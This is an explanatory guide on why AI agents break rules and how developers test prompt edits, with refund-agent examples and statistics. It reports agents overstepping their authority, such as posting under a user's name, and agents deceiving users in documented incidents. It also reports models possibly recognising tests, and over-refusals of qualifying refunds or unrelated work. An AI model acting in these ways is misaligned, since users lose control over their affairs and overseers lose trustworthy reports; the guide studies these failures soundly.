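When the text was longest, many of the wrong answers were claims that it didn't contain enough information. A support agent might similarly tell a customer that it can't find the shop's refund policy, even though the policy is in its context. In a trace, that reply is a clue that the model failed to find the rule rather than decided to ignore it.

Long conversations differ from short ones in more than length, so length may not cause the failure. The customer may have changed the subject, argued, or mentioned a second order, and the harness may have compacted the history. To isolate length, the developer can switch compaction off, keep the rule and the final request the same, and vary the amount of harmless conversation between them. If the agent breaks the rule just as often after two harmless turns as after 50, length isn't the cause.

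### Contradictions and habits

Suppose the shop's system prompt sets a 30-day limit on refunds, but an old help page gives the limit as 60 days. The agent searches the help pages, finds the 60-day limit and pays a late refund. The trace will show that the agent relied on that limit, and if the developer corrects the page and replays the run, the agent should refuse the refund. Putting the 30-day rule in capital letters might make the agent follow it, but customers would still find the wrong limit on the website.

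Users can also contradict the system prompt. Providers rank its instructions above a customer's message, but models don't always follow that ranking. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents kept to a rule when someone pushed back in a second message, under ten conditions that differed in the pressure an employee had applied at the start. After a neutral objection, gpt-oss-120b followed the rule every time in nine of the ten conditions. After an objection about cost, it did so in only three, and compliance fell to 64% in the worst condition, where the initial pressure had invoked a manager.

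The developer can check for this at the shop by replaying the conversation without the customer's objection. If the agent no longer gives the late refund, the prompt may need to explain what to do when a customer argues. A bare prohibition leaves the agent to decide whether a good argument counts as an exception.

A habit from training is harder to spot because the trace shows no cause for it. OpenAI's models, for example, had a trained habit of mentioning goblins. The developer can remove the rule, give the model a few ordinary requests with a short prompt, and see whether the behaviour still appears. An instruction against a habit has to work at every step where the habit could appear, so even a small failure rate per step adds up over a long run.

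### Limits that nobody wrote down

Many users never state where an agent's authority ends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed it in such cases. The researchers developed 44 real incidents into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and office work. Each task had a hidden list of actions that the user had not authorised. In one task, a user asks the agent to work out why some code won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent oversteps if it posts there under the user's name.

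They tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model did every task twice in each of three harnesses, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 under the same conditions. More reasoning barely changed the average, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

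The study measures how well agents infer an unstated limit, because nothing the agents could read named the forbidden action or warned against it. The 19.2% figure is therefore not the rate at which agents break written rules. It also isn't the rate of overstepping in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations that tempt agents to overstep.

The pressures to overstep were often ordinary. Some instructions gave a goal without saying how far the agent could go, some contradicted one of the user's standing settings, and in other tasks the permitted method took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures like these and in 17.6% when an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Models may have had more training in resisting attacks than in resisting convenience, but the study did not test that.

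Agents tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times each in every combination of model, effort and harness. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of those sets of three would include at least one case, but only 24.3% did. This concentration suggests that a developer can look for the wording or circumstances that cause overstepping.

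In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents overstep less often when the user states the limits. The requests were harmless, such as tidying a folder that also holds the only copy of some passwords. Each task had two versions, identical except for a block of text that set out what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that block and in none with it. The reported statistics match 13 oversteps in 76 pairs of runs, so the true rate with the limits stated could still be as high as about 4%. Removing the block also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model the researchers compared across several products.

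How often an agent overstepped also depended on its harness, the product around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness, and rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. *SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark designed to provoke this behaviour in coding agents, found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks, close to Zhang and colleagues' average.

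Asking the user when unsure may not be enough to keep an agent within its instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. Among the runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, 68% contained no question until after the first forbidden action. Asking too often also annoys people. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 276 cases in which an agent took a serious step without asking and 81 in which it asked when it should have gone ahead.

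Even a stated limit can leave room for disagreement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an AI agent had to send a booking agent the performance dates from a musician's records. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket type. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the language model judging the runs classed it as harmless context. The shop's rule has a similar gap, because it forbids late refunds but doesn't mention vouchers. If the agent gives a customer a voucher for the full price of the kettle, the developer can ask a few colleagues whether the rule allows it. If they disagree, the wording is at fault, and even a stronger model would have to guess.

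### Rules in plain view, and what newer models do

Agents sometimes break a clear rule that is in their context and that nothing contradicts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent also tried to deceive the user. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show how often this happens. None of the agents took effective steps to erase the evidence from their logs, so a developer who kept a full trace could have found what happened.

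Newer models seem to do this less. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave two copies of a model separate jobs on a shared system, with a written record of which resources belonged to each. The software allowed each agent to interfere with the other's work. In the most tempting version, the harness rewarded each agent for beating the other, listed the harmful action as an option and stated what the agent would gain from it. Older models interfered in about nine out of ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 interfered in none of 100 runs.

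However, the newer models mostly cited the harm to the other agent when they refused, rather than the written assignment, so they might be less careful with a rule whose purpose they can't see. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised it was being tested.

Newer models can also follow more rules at once. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 followed every rule in fewer than half of its texts once there were two rules, while GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven. Claude Opus 4.6 did so at three rules and Claude Opus 4.7 at six. The other problems remain. Claude Sonnet 5 failed every time with 80 rules, and it exceeded the unstated limits of its authority in 16% to 20% of Zhang and colleagues' runs.

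Models now follow a single clear instruction very well when nothing opposes it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave six models document reviews to do, with one sentence that either required or prohibited helper agents. The models obeyed in all 1,200 runs. Because none of the 600 runs that prohibited helpers had a violation, the true rate of disobedience is probably below 0.5%. If the shop's agent broke its refund rule 0.5% of the time, its 600 late requests a month could still lead to three wrong refunds.

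## Prompt edits that cause new failures, and prompt edits that work

Suppose the agent obeys the new line in the shop's prompt, "Never refund an order more than 30 days after delivery", and late refunds almost stop. A week later, a customer complains that the shop charged her twice for a toaster that arrived two months ago. The agent confirms the double charge but refuses to return the second payment, because the toaster arrived more than 30 days ago. The developer wrote the line for customers who no longer want what they bought, but its wording covers all refunds.

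### A line that reaches every request

The system prompt is part of every conversation, so a patch for one kind of request can change how the agent handles the others. Suppose the shop's agent handles 600 late refund requests and 9,000 other conversations a month, and the patch prevents 30 of the 32 wrong refunds. If the patch also makes the agent mishandle one in 300 of the other conversations, it causes 30 new failures, as many as it prevents. Replaying the kettle conversation would show the improvement but none of the new failures, and the developer would need about 900 runs of ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

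Even text that contains no instructions can do harm. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a program that improves prompts automatically. They also ran it in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The most damaging version scattered facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the instructions, and correct answers fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses to this version, the model copied the placeholder from the required answer format instead of replacing it with its answer. The search was designed to find bad cases, so ordinary edits will rarely do so much damage. But they can still affect tasks that seem largely unrelated, as the limits on message length in Claude Code appear to have done.

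A rule can also stop unrelated work. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) spent six weeks recording the mistakes of AI agents that edited his private notes and scripts, then replayed five of the mistakes. One of his rules told the agent to ask before starting non-essential technical work when a deadline was near. The replays used old copies of his files but the current date, so the deadlines looked close. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in seven of 30 runs, including all six meant to test a rule about time estimates. The date mismatch was a flaw in the experiment, but a real deadline could have had the same effect.

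Showing the model a rule only when it applies can limit such effects. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate instructions for each family of tasks, because a rule that helps one family may harm another. The system requires evidence from several families before it applies a rule to all of them. The shop could load its refund rules only when a customer asks for a refund, but the harness would then have to recognise those requests reliably.

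### An instruction to write a best estimate

Manglik and colleagues recorded a case in which a reasonable instruction broke working behaviour. They had a coding agent revise the harness of their spreadsheet agent over several rounds. In one version, the coding agent could read the harness's source code but received no traces or report on them. Its first revision raised the pass rate on unseen tasks from 41% to 80%. In the next round, it told the spreadsheet agent to "write your best estimate rather than leaving it as None" when unsure of a value, and the pass rate fell to 58%.

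The advice would suit many office tasks, but in this benchmark some cells had to stay blank, and the grader required every cell to match the correct answer exactly. The agent had been leaving those cells empty, but with the advice it filled them with guesses, spaces or "N/A".

The researchers found this error in 12 of 13 tasks that newly failed. Thirteen failures are too few to explain a 22-point fall on a test of about 100 tasks. The count may come from the separate set of 50 tasks used to choose between versions, or the edit may have caused other failures. The score on that set also fell, from 72% to 56%, so the experiment's selection rule kept the earlier version with the 80% pass rate.

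Access to the traces can help a coding agent undo its mistakes. On a benchmark of long professional tasks, a coding agent that received reports added a planning step, and the agent it was editing began to hand in plans instead of answers. The next report identified the problem, and the coding agent removed the step. The version without traces or reports made a different harmful change on the same benchmark and did not recover.

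The effect on final scores is less certain. In the first spreadsheet trial, the coding agent scored 80% both with only the source code and with reports from Insights Generator. In a second trial, it scored 75.8% with only the source code, 82.8% with raw traces and 87.9% with the reports.

### Edits fitted to a few failures

Developers often try to fix a prompt by adding an example instead of a rule. The shop's developer might add the kettle conversation, with a polite refusal as the correct ending. If every example ends in a refusal, the examples misrepresent what customers ask for, even though each one is correct, and the agent may start to refuse customers who qualify for a refund.

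Edits based on observed failures can lower an agent's success rate. In one test in *Harness-R1* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash received full evidence of an agent's failures in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and wrote rules for the harness to apply while the agent worked. The number of successful tasks fell from 208 to 177 out of 500. Of the 39 valid patches, 21 lowered the success rate on their batch of tasks, 12 raised it and six made no difference.

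The worst patch reduced one batch from seven successes in ten to none. It estimated how far the agent had got and forced the next action to match. When a task involved two objects, the patch made the agent put down the first before it had collected the second, which the agent had previously handled correctly. The patches were code, which the agent could not ignore, so the same mistake in a prompt might do less damage. With so few tasks in a batch, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

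*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) describes "surgical fixes that backfire", which are small edits that are right for the observed run but disrupt others. In that study, a language model adjusted the numerical settings of simple control programs, so it is only an analogy for editing prompts. The model also tended to change programs that already worked well, to guard against risks that had not appeared. It did this in 12.6% of episodes of the video game Pong and 14.2% of episodes of CartPole, a balancing task.

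### Correction examples in a four-part retail agent

Even when a developer knows which part of an agent fails most, editing that part's prompt can make the agent perform worse. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studied an agent for τ-bench's simulated shop. The agent used four language-model calls, each with its own prompt. A query rewriter restates the customer's request. A planner works out what the customer wants and lists the details. A router picks a tool and fills in its arguments. After the harness runs the tool, a response generator writes the reply.

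For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reference output for every module. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored how badly the agent's own output missed the reference, from 0 to 0.99. If sᵢ is the score for module i, the failure index for the run is

F = −Σ ln(1 − sᵢ),

where the sum covers the four modules and a lower value is better. A module with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the index, and one with a score of 0.95 adds 3.0, so one severe error outweighs several moderate ones. The index agreed well with a simpler check. On the tasks later used to test the patches, it averaged 1.87 when the agent's first tool matched the reference and 4.69 when it did not.

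The researchers measured how much each module contributed to the failures by replacing its output with the reference, rerunning the later modules and recording how far the index fell. Across 500 tasks with GPT-4o mini, the average fall was 1.018 for the router, 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the response generator and 0.357 for the query rewriter. Each figure includes both the module's own error, which the replacement removes, and the effect on later modules. The fall was also largest for the router with two other models and on a smaller set of airline tasks.

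The researchers then tried to correct the router by adding five examples of its worst mistakes to its prompt, each with the input, the wrong output and the right one. They left its instructions unchanged. In one example, a customer wanted to change a delivery address, but the router had picked the tool for changing the items in an order. They patched the other modules the same way and ran each patched agent on tasks that had not supplied any examples. In the table, a positive change means the agent got worse.

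| Model | Test tasks | Index before | Change with examples in the router | Change with examples in the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 111 | 3.687 | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | 3.533 | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | 3.601 | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The difference between patching the router and patching the rewriter is statistically significant for GPT-4o mini (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons) and Qwen3-32B, but not for Llama 4 Scout. The improvement from patching the rewriter is not significant by itself after correction (p = 0.086 for GPT-4o mini).

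The patched router became worse at choosing tools. With GPT-4o mini, the first tool matched the reference in 37.8% of tasks before the patch and 33.3% after it. With Qwen3-32B, the figure fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. The rewriter patch raised the match rate to 44.1% for GPT-4o mini and left it unchanged for Qwen3-32B, so Qwen3-32B's better index did not come from choosing the right tool more often.

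The router still had the most room for improvement. When the researchers replaced its output with the correct action on the test tasks, GPT-4o mini's index fell by 2.007, about ten times the gain from patching the rewriter. But they did not find a prompt edit that produced a similar gain. Having GPT-5 rewrite the router's instructions changed the index by only −0.014, and using a stronger model in the router made almost no difference either. The harm therefore came from these correction examples and does not show that every edit to a router is dangerous.

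Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the router's usual errors, so correcting the router disrupts them. They call this a "linguistic contract". As evidence, they measured how often the router did better when the modules before it supplied reference outputs. This happened in 98.2% of tasks with GPT-4o mini, 96.0% with Qwen3-32B and none with Llama 4 Scout. The router patch did harm only with the first two models, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The measure also describes how the router responds to better input, so it is weak evidence about whether the response generator had adapted to the router.

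The drop in correct tool choices suggests a simpler explanation, because it occurs before the response generator runs. Five examples of severe mistakes may have led the router to favour the tools they mentioned. The examples may also have been a poor match for the test tasks. GPT-4o mini's first tool choice was correct in 97.6% of the tasks the examples came from, compared with 37.8% of the test tasks. Qwen3-32B was given examples of GPT-4o mini's mistakes instead of its own, although borrowed examples did help its rewriter.

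The study covers only one arrangement of modules, one simulated shop for testing the patches, and the agent's first action in each conversation. Its results are a good reason to try the same examples in two places before choosing one, but weak evidence that developers should always patch the rewriter.

Other parts of a product can depend on an agent's old behaviour when ordinary software reads its output. Suppose the shop counts refusals by searching replies for "we cannot refund". If a prompt edit makes the agent write "this order no longer qualifies" instead, the count will drop to zero while the number of refusals stays the same.

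Edits can also change each other's effects. *DAAF* (2026) tested replacements for parts that many requests share, such as instructions, routing rules and stored knowledge. Single replacements had a measurable effect in 11.36% of cases, compared with 31.02% for combined replacements. An edit that seems to do nothing alone may therefore help or hurt once other edits are in place.

### Old rules and new models

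Developers add rules faster than they remove them. The rules in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. He cut them by hand to 11,877 words, and they grew by 27% over the next three weeks. He also cites a survey by Cai and colleagues of 99 practitioners, 78% of whom said they had changed rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding prohibitions.

It is unclear how much harm the extra length does. In the tests with many simultaneous rules, models followed each rule less reliably. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which the length of a rule file, its order and its contradictions had no statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

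A rule may also stop being useful when the model changes. For example, Anthropic advises deleting "check your work" instructions for Claude Opus 5. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi looked for other such rules among five old fixes in his project. For each one, he copied the project as it stood just before the fix and ran the original task with and without it. One fix told agents to read the newest entry in a log first, because an agent had quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all six runs, including the three without the rule.

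This suggests the rule may be unnecessary, but three successful runs are weak evidence. A model that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three about 5% of the time. The original mistake also involved a different model, so the researcher may not have recreated whatever triggered it.

Another rule seems never to have worked. Agents had been predicting hours for mechanical tasks, so the rule told them these normally take one to five minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated at least twice the actual time in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it. A project can keep such a rule for months because nobody tests what happens without it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model each rule was for and when to test it again. His 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

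Some edits do transfer between models. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts using only Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Many of the optimised prompts explain the task in detail, which can help any model that lacks that information. An instruction that corrects one model's recurring mistake is less likely to help another model.

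### A symptom that disappears while its cause remains

OpenAI already knew the cause of the behaviour when it added the instruction against goblins to Codex. A developer who does not know the cause may assume the problem is fixed because the symptom has disappeared.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that in 45% to 67% of episodes in an experiment with small models, the agent asked the user a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again instead of acting. The harness had left the agent's own question out of the input for the next step, so the model had no record of having asked it, although the repetition looked like a failure to use the answer. When the researchers included the question, the repetition stopped completely on both models they tested.

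Adding a line such as "Never ask the same question twice" might have done nothing here, because the model could not see the first question. It could also have stopped the agent from asking again when an answer was unclear. The researchers make a similar point about training the model not to repeat itself. In a later experiment, one of their changes to a model's weights caused the same repetition even with the corrected harness, so repetition alone could not show whether the harness or the weights were the cause.

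The shop's developer could make this mistake by telling the agent to refuse a refund whenever a delivery date can be read two ways. That would stop most late refunds, but it would also deny refunds to some customers who qualify. The lookup tool would still return ambiguous dates for every other purpose.

Suppose a customer asks on 20 May 2026 whether a toaster is still under its one-year warranty. The tool gives the delivery date as "05/06/2025", meaning 6 May, so the warranty has expired. The agent reads the date as 5 June and promises a free repair. The refund statistics would still look excellent, and nobody would trace the repair bill back to the kettle case.

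### When a prompt edit is the right repair

Many faults are in the prompt itself. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies them from research papers and providers' guides, including missing context, ambiguous or contradictory instructions, incorrect facts and unspecified output formats. For most of these, it recommends correcting or completing the text. The paper is a survey, so it doesn't measure how often each remedy succeeds.

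Missing information is the clearest case of a problem that a prompt edit can fix. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days over Christmas and nobody tells the agent, even a better model will still refuse those returns. Adding a sentence to the prompt with the new period and its dates fixes the problem, and that sentence is true for every customer. If the period changes often, the agent should look it up with a tool instead, because someone will eventually forget to update the prompt.

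When a policy is ambiguous, the shop needs to decide what it means before the developer rewords the prompt. For example, it is unclear whether the 30-day rule covers vouchers or duplicate payments. Once a manager has decided, the developer can write: "The 30-day limit applies to returns of unwanted goods. It does not apply to duplicate payments." Unlike "Never refund", this wording specifies which cases the rule covers. The shop also needs to decide how to resolve contradictory instructions, as it did when it limited its instruction about faulty products to orders that still qualify for a refund.

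A wrong tool description misleads the model when it chooses an action. Suppose the shop's exchange tool accepts only one call per order, but its description omits this limit. A customer asks to swap two items, the agent exchanges the first, and the tool rejects the second. Adding "Include all items in one call" to the description gives the model the missing information. The developer should also check that the tool accepts several items in a single call.

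GEPA improved one prompt by adding information that the original left out. The prompt was for a module that wrote an agent's second search query when a question required facts from several documents. The original told the module only to produce a query from the question and a summary of what the agent had found so far. The new prompt explained that the first search had already used the original question, so the second should look for what was still missing. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question asked about the wider region, the module should search for the region.

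GEPA also improved the agent's other prompts, and GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this benchmark, HotpotQA, rose from 38% to 69%. A new employee would have needed the same explanation. A developer can test a prompt by asking a colleague to do the task using the prompt and the input. If the colleague needs to ask a question, the answer probably belongs in the prompt.

In all these cases, the model can already do the task once it has the right information, and the added text is correct for every request that includes it. Prompt edits are a weaker choice when the model already has the information but doesn't use it, or when a single mistake is serious enough to justify a check in code.

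### What automatic optimisers do differently

GEPA also uses a language model to read failures and rewrite prompts, much as a developer would. The main difference is in how it decides which edits to keep. Before it starts, it divides the available tasks into one set for finding improvements and another for choosing between versions. It then repeats the same cycle until it has used up its budget of runs:

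1. It picks an existing version of the prompts and runs the agent on a small batch of tasks.
2. A language model reads the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt of one module.
3. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it unless the score improves.
4. If the new version survives, GEPA scores it on the tasks in the second set and adds it to a pool.

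At the end, it returns the version with the best average score on the second set. The researchers then measure that version on a third set of tasks that the search did not use.

GEPA also keeps any version that has the best score on at least one task, even if another has a higher average, unless another version makes it redundant. It then chooses which of these versions to build on, more often picking those that lead on many tasks. Later edits can therefore build on a prompt that handles exchanges especially well, even if it is mediocre at refunds.

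A developer who keeps adding lines to the current prompt has only one version to build on. Agrawal and colleagues tested a similar strategy, always revising the prompt with the best average score so far. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, this lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9% to 30.4%, while GEPA's usual method raised it to 38.6%. The strategy raised scores on the other three benchmarks in that comparison, but by less than GEPA's usual method did.

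The table gives average scores across six benchmarks covering mathematics, research questions, instruction following and privacy. MIPROv2 is an earlier optimiser that can also add worked examples to prompts. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

| Model | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | Not tested | 65.2 |

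On Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA used most of its runs only to score new versions of the prompt, and it reached its best results after learning from 79 to 737 runs. Developers who patch prompts by hand usually put more effort into diagnosing the failure than into testing the fix. A developer may spend an afternoon reading a trace and then test the new line only on that conversation.

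Optimisers can still make an agent worse. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the AIME problems from 27.3% to 20.0%. GEPA has an optional step that combines the best prompts for different modules from separate versions. With this step, Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench fell from 36.9% to 28.2%, while GPT-4.1 Mini's rose from 47.8% to 56.0%. The researchers think they used the step at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B. Training also beat GEPA on the AIME problems, 38% to 32%.

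GEPA's large gains may not carry over to a mature product. Some of the original prompts were only a sentence long and left out a lot of useful information, and the models date from 2025. In Chen and colleagues' more recent tests, prompt edits alone, including GEPA's, fell well short of repairing the whole harness. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a similar finding by Lin and colleagues, whose automated improvements came mainly from tools, memory and other software around the model, and less from system prompt edits.

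*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) addresses a problem that arises when a model keeps rewriting a long set of instructions. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the model sometimes compressed everything it had learned into a much shorter summary, and performance dropped sharply. The researchers call this "context collapse", and also warn that optimisers tend to produce short, general prompts, which lack the details agents need for long tasks.

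ACE therefore keeps a playbook of separate entries and makes small edits to it. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) writes the rule as

Pₜ₊₁ = Apply(Pₜ, Δₜ),

where Pₜ is the current playbook and Δₜ is the set of edits drawn from the latest run. The model's weights stay the same. Because the entries are separate, a developer can delete one that causes trouble and leave the rest alone. *DeepEdu-F* adds that the rule leaves open how to write the edits and which entries to show the model as the playbook grows, and that poor choices about either can stop the agent from improving.

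Any optimiser that selects edits by score also depends on what the score measures. If the shop scored its agent only on avoiding late refunds, a prompt that refused every refund would get full marks. The shop would have to score the agent on customers who are owed refunds too, such as the woman who paid twice for her toaster.

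## Testing a fix and releasing it

The shop's developer has three changes ready: a clear date from the lookup tool, a narrower instruction about faulty products, and a date check in the refund tool. If all three are switched on, the refund tool will block every late refund, so the number of late payments will drop to zero even if the agent still misreads every date. The developer therefore has to test the first two changes separately and count how often the agent tries to pay a late refund.

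### Writing down the prediction

Before testing, the developer should write down what each change will affect and what it won't. For the new date format, the developer might predict that late refund attempts on orders with ambiguous dates will fall from 12% to 2% or less, and that refunds to customers who qualify will stay the same. Late refunds for broken kettles should continue, because the date did not cause them. If those stop too, either the diagnosis was incomplete or something is wrong with the test.

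The note should also include the number of runs, the grading rule and the result that would make the developer drop the change, because people who choose these after seeing the results can usually find some measure that improved.

### Tests built from the failure

The failed conversation is the first test. The developer then makes variants that each change one detail: an order that arrived 29, 30 or 31 days ago, a toaster instead of a kettle, an upset customer, or a conversation long enough to trigger compaction. Some of the variants must end in a refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similarly balanced set of tests for web search in its chat product, with some questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and others that did not, such as who founded Apple.

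Each test also needs a clear right answer. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, would give the same verdict. Every run should start from a clean copy of the environment, because anything left from an earlier run can help or hinder the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history from earlier attempts.

The developer should set some cases aside and not look at them while working on the fix. All variants of one conversation belong on the same side of this split, since a fix tuned on one variant will probably also work on the others. A fix can do much worse on cases it wasn't tuned on. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using one year of data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on a later year. Once the developer edits the prompt in response to failures in the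 reserved set, that set is no longer unseen, and the developer has to replace it with new complaints.

A regression set holds tasks that the agent already handles well, such as exchanges, address changes and duplicate payments. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, so a drop suggests that the change broke something. Tests for the late refund can move into this set once the agent passes them reliably.

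### How many runs the comparison takes

The developer runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and compares their failure rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, the number of runs needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the stated size. The formula assumes that runs are independent and the rates stay constant during the test. It is only approximate when the expected number of failures is small.

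Suppose a fix cuts failures from 10% to 5%. Then n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per version. With 50 runs per version, the developer would detect this improvement only about 16% of the time. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs per version, because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which is small here. Large effects need far fewer runs. If the kettle conversation ended in a late refund in 40% of runs before the fix and 10% after it, about 29 runs per version would be enough.

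A coding agent's benchmark score can vary even when nothing changes between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. At the median level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement would take nine passes through the benchmark per version, or 4,500 task attempts. Detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 passes. Neither agent harness in the study used compaction, so the results don't include any noise that compaction adds.

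### Pairing runs by task

Some tasks are hard for both versions and others are easy for both. Comparing the versions task by task removes much of this shared variation. Let f be the share of tasks that the old version fails and the new one passes, and b the share that go the other way. The formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives for paired tests is then equivalent to

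n = 7.85 × [f + b − (f − b)²] / (f − b)².

The saving depends on how many tasks change their result. The shares in this table are examples.

| Change to detect | Runs per version, unpaired | Tasks fixed and broken | Runs per version, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fall from 40% to 10% | 29 | 32% and 2% | 22 |
| Failures fall from 10% to 5% | 432 | 6% and 1% | 212 |
| Successes fall from 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 2% and 5% | 603 |

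Kotawala found that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Pairing will help less if an agent's results vary widely from run to run, because its result on a task can then change by chance. Kotawala also warns that three of the five standard tools and formulas he examined give half the correct sample size if the user multiplies their output by one minus the correlation between the versions. In his example, this gives 515 tasks instead of the required 1,028.

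McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the tasks whose result changed. If an edit has no effect, each of those tasks is as likely to have improved as to have got worse. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) report the counts the test needs in *AgentFixer*. They revised the prompts of an IBM agent and compared its results on 204 web tasks before and after. The p-values below come from applying the exact version of the test to their counts.

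| Model | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

All three models improved, but only GPT-4o's result would be unusual if the edits had done nothing. The models were tested on the same tasks, so their results are not three independent experiments. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) adds that the test treats each result as fixed, so it does not measure how much a second run would differ. Its researchers repeated part of their comparison for this reason.

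The list of broken tasks is useful even when the test is inconclusive. If the new version fails a duplicate-payment case that the old one passed, the developer can run that case 20 more times with each version and read the traces.

### Why 20 runs of 20 tasks are not 400 tasks

Running the kettle conversation 400 times measures the failure rate for that conversation precisely, but provides almost no information about how often the agent fails on exchanges or warranties. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting a model upgrade on its one task takes about 21 runs with each model, and warns that a test with many tasks and few attempts at each measures something different.

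Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty and W how much runs of the same task differ. Additional runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

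With those values, running 400 different tasks once each gives a standard error (the typical error of the estimate) of 2.5 percentage points. Running 20 tasks 20 times each also takes 400 runs, but the standard error is 6.8 points, about the same as running 55 tasks once each. Running each task a second time cuts the variance by a third, and additional runs can't cut it by more than two thirds in total. After a few runs per task, the money is better spent on new tasks.

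Related tasks cause a similar problem. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled when he accounted for several questions sharing each passage. Ten variants of the kettle conversation are related in the same way, so they provide less evidence than ten separate complaints would.

Results from a few tasks can easily mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compared two configurations on five tasks, and one task appeared to improve by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over three repeats, both configurations scored 0.8 on that task every time. Averaging the repeats gave five observations instead of 15, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

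### Removing a prompt line by line

A fix may involve removing text, and a developer who inherits a long prompt needs to know which lines affect the agent's behaviour. The developer can find out by ablation, which means deleting one line at a time, running the tests and comparing the results with those for the full prompt.

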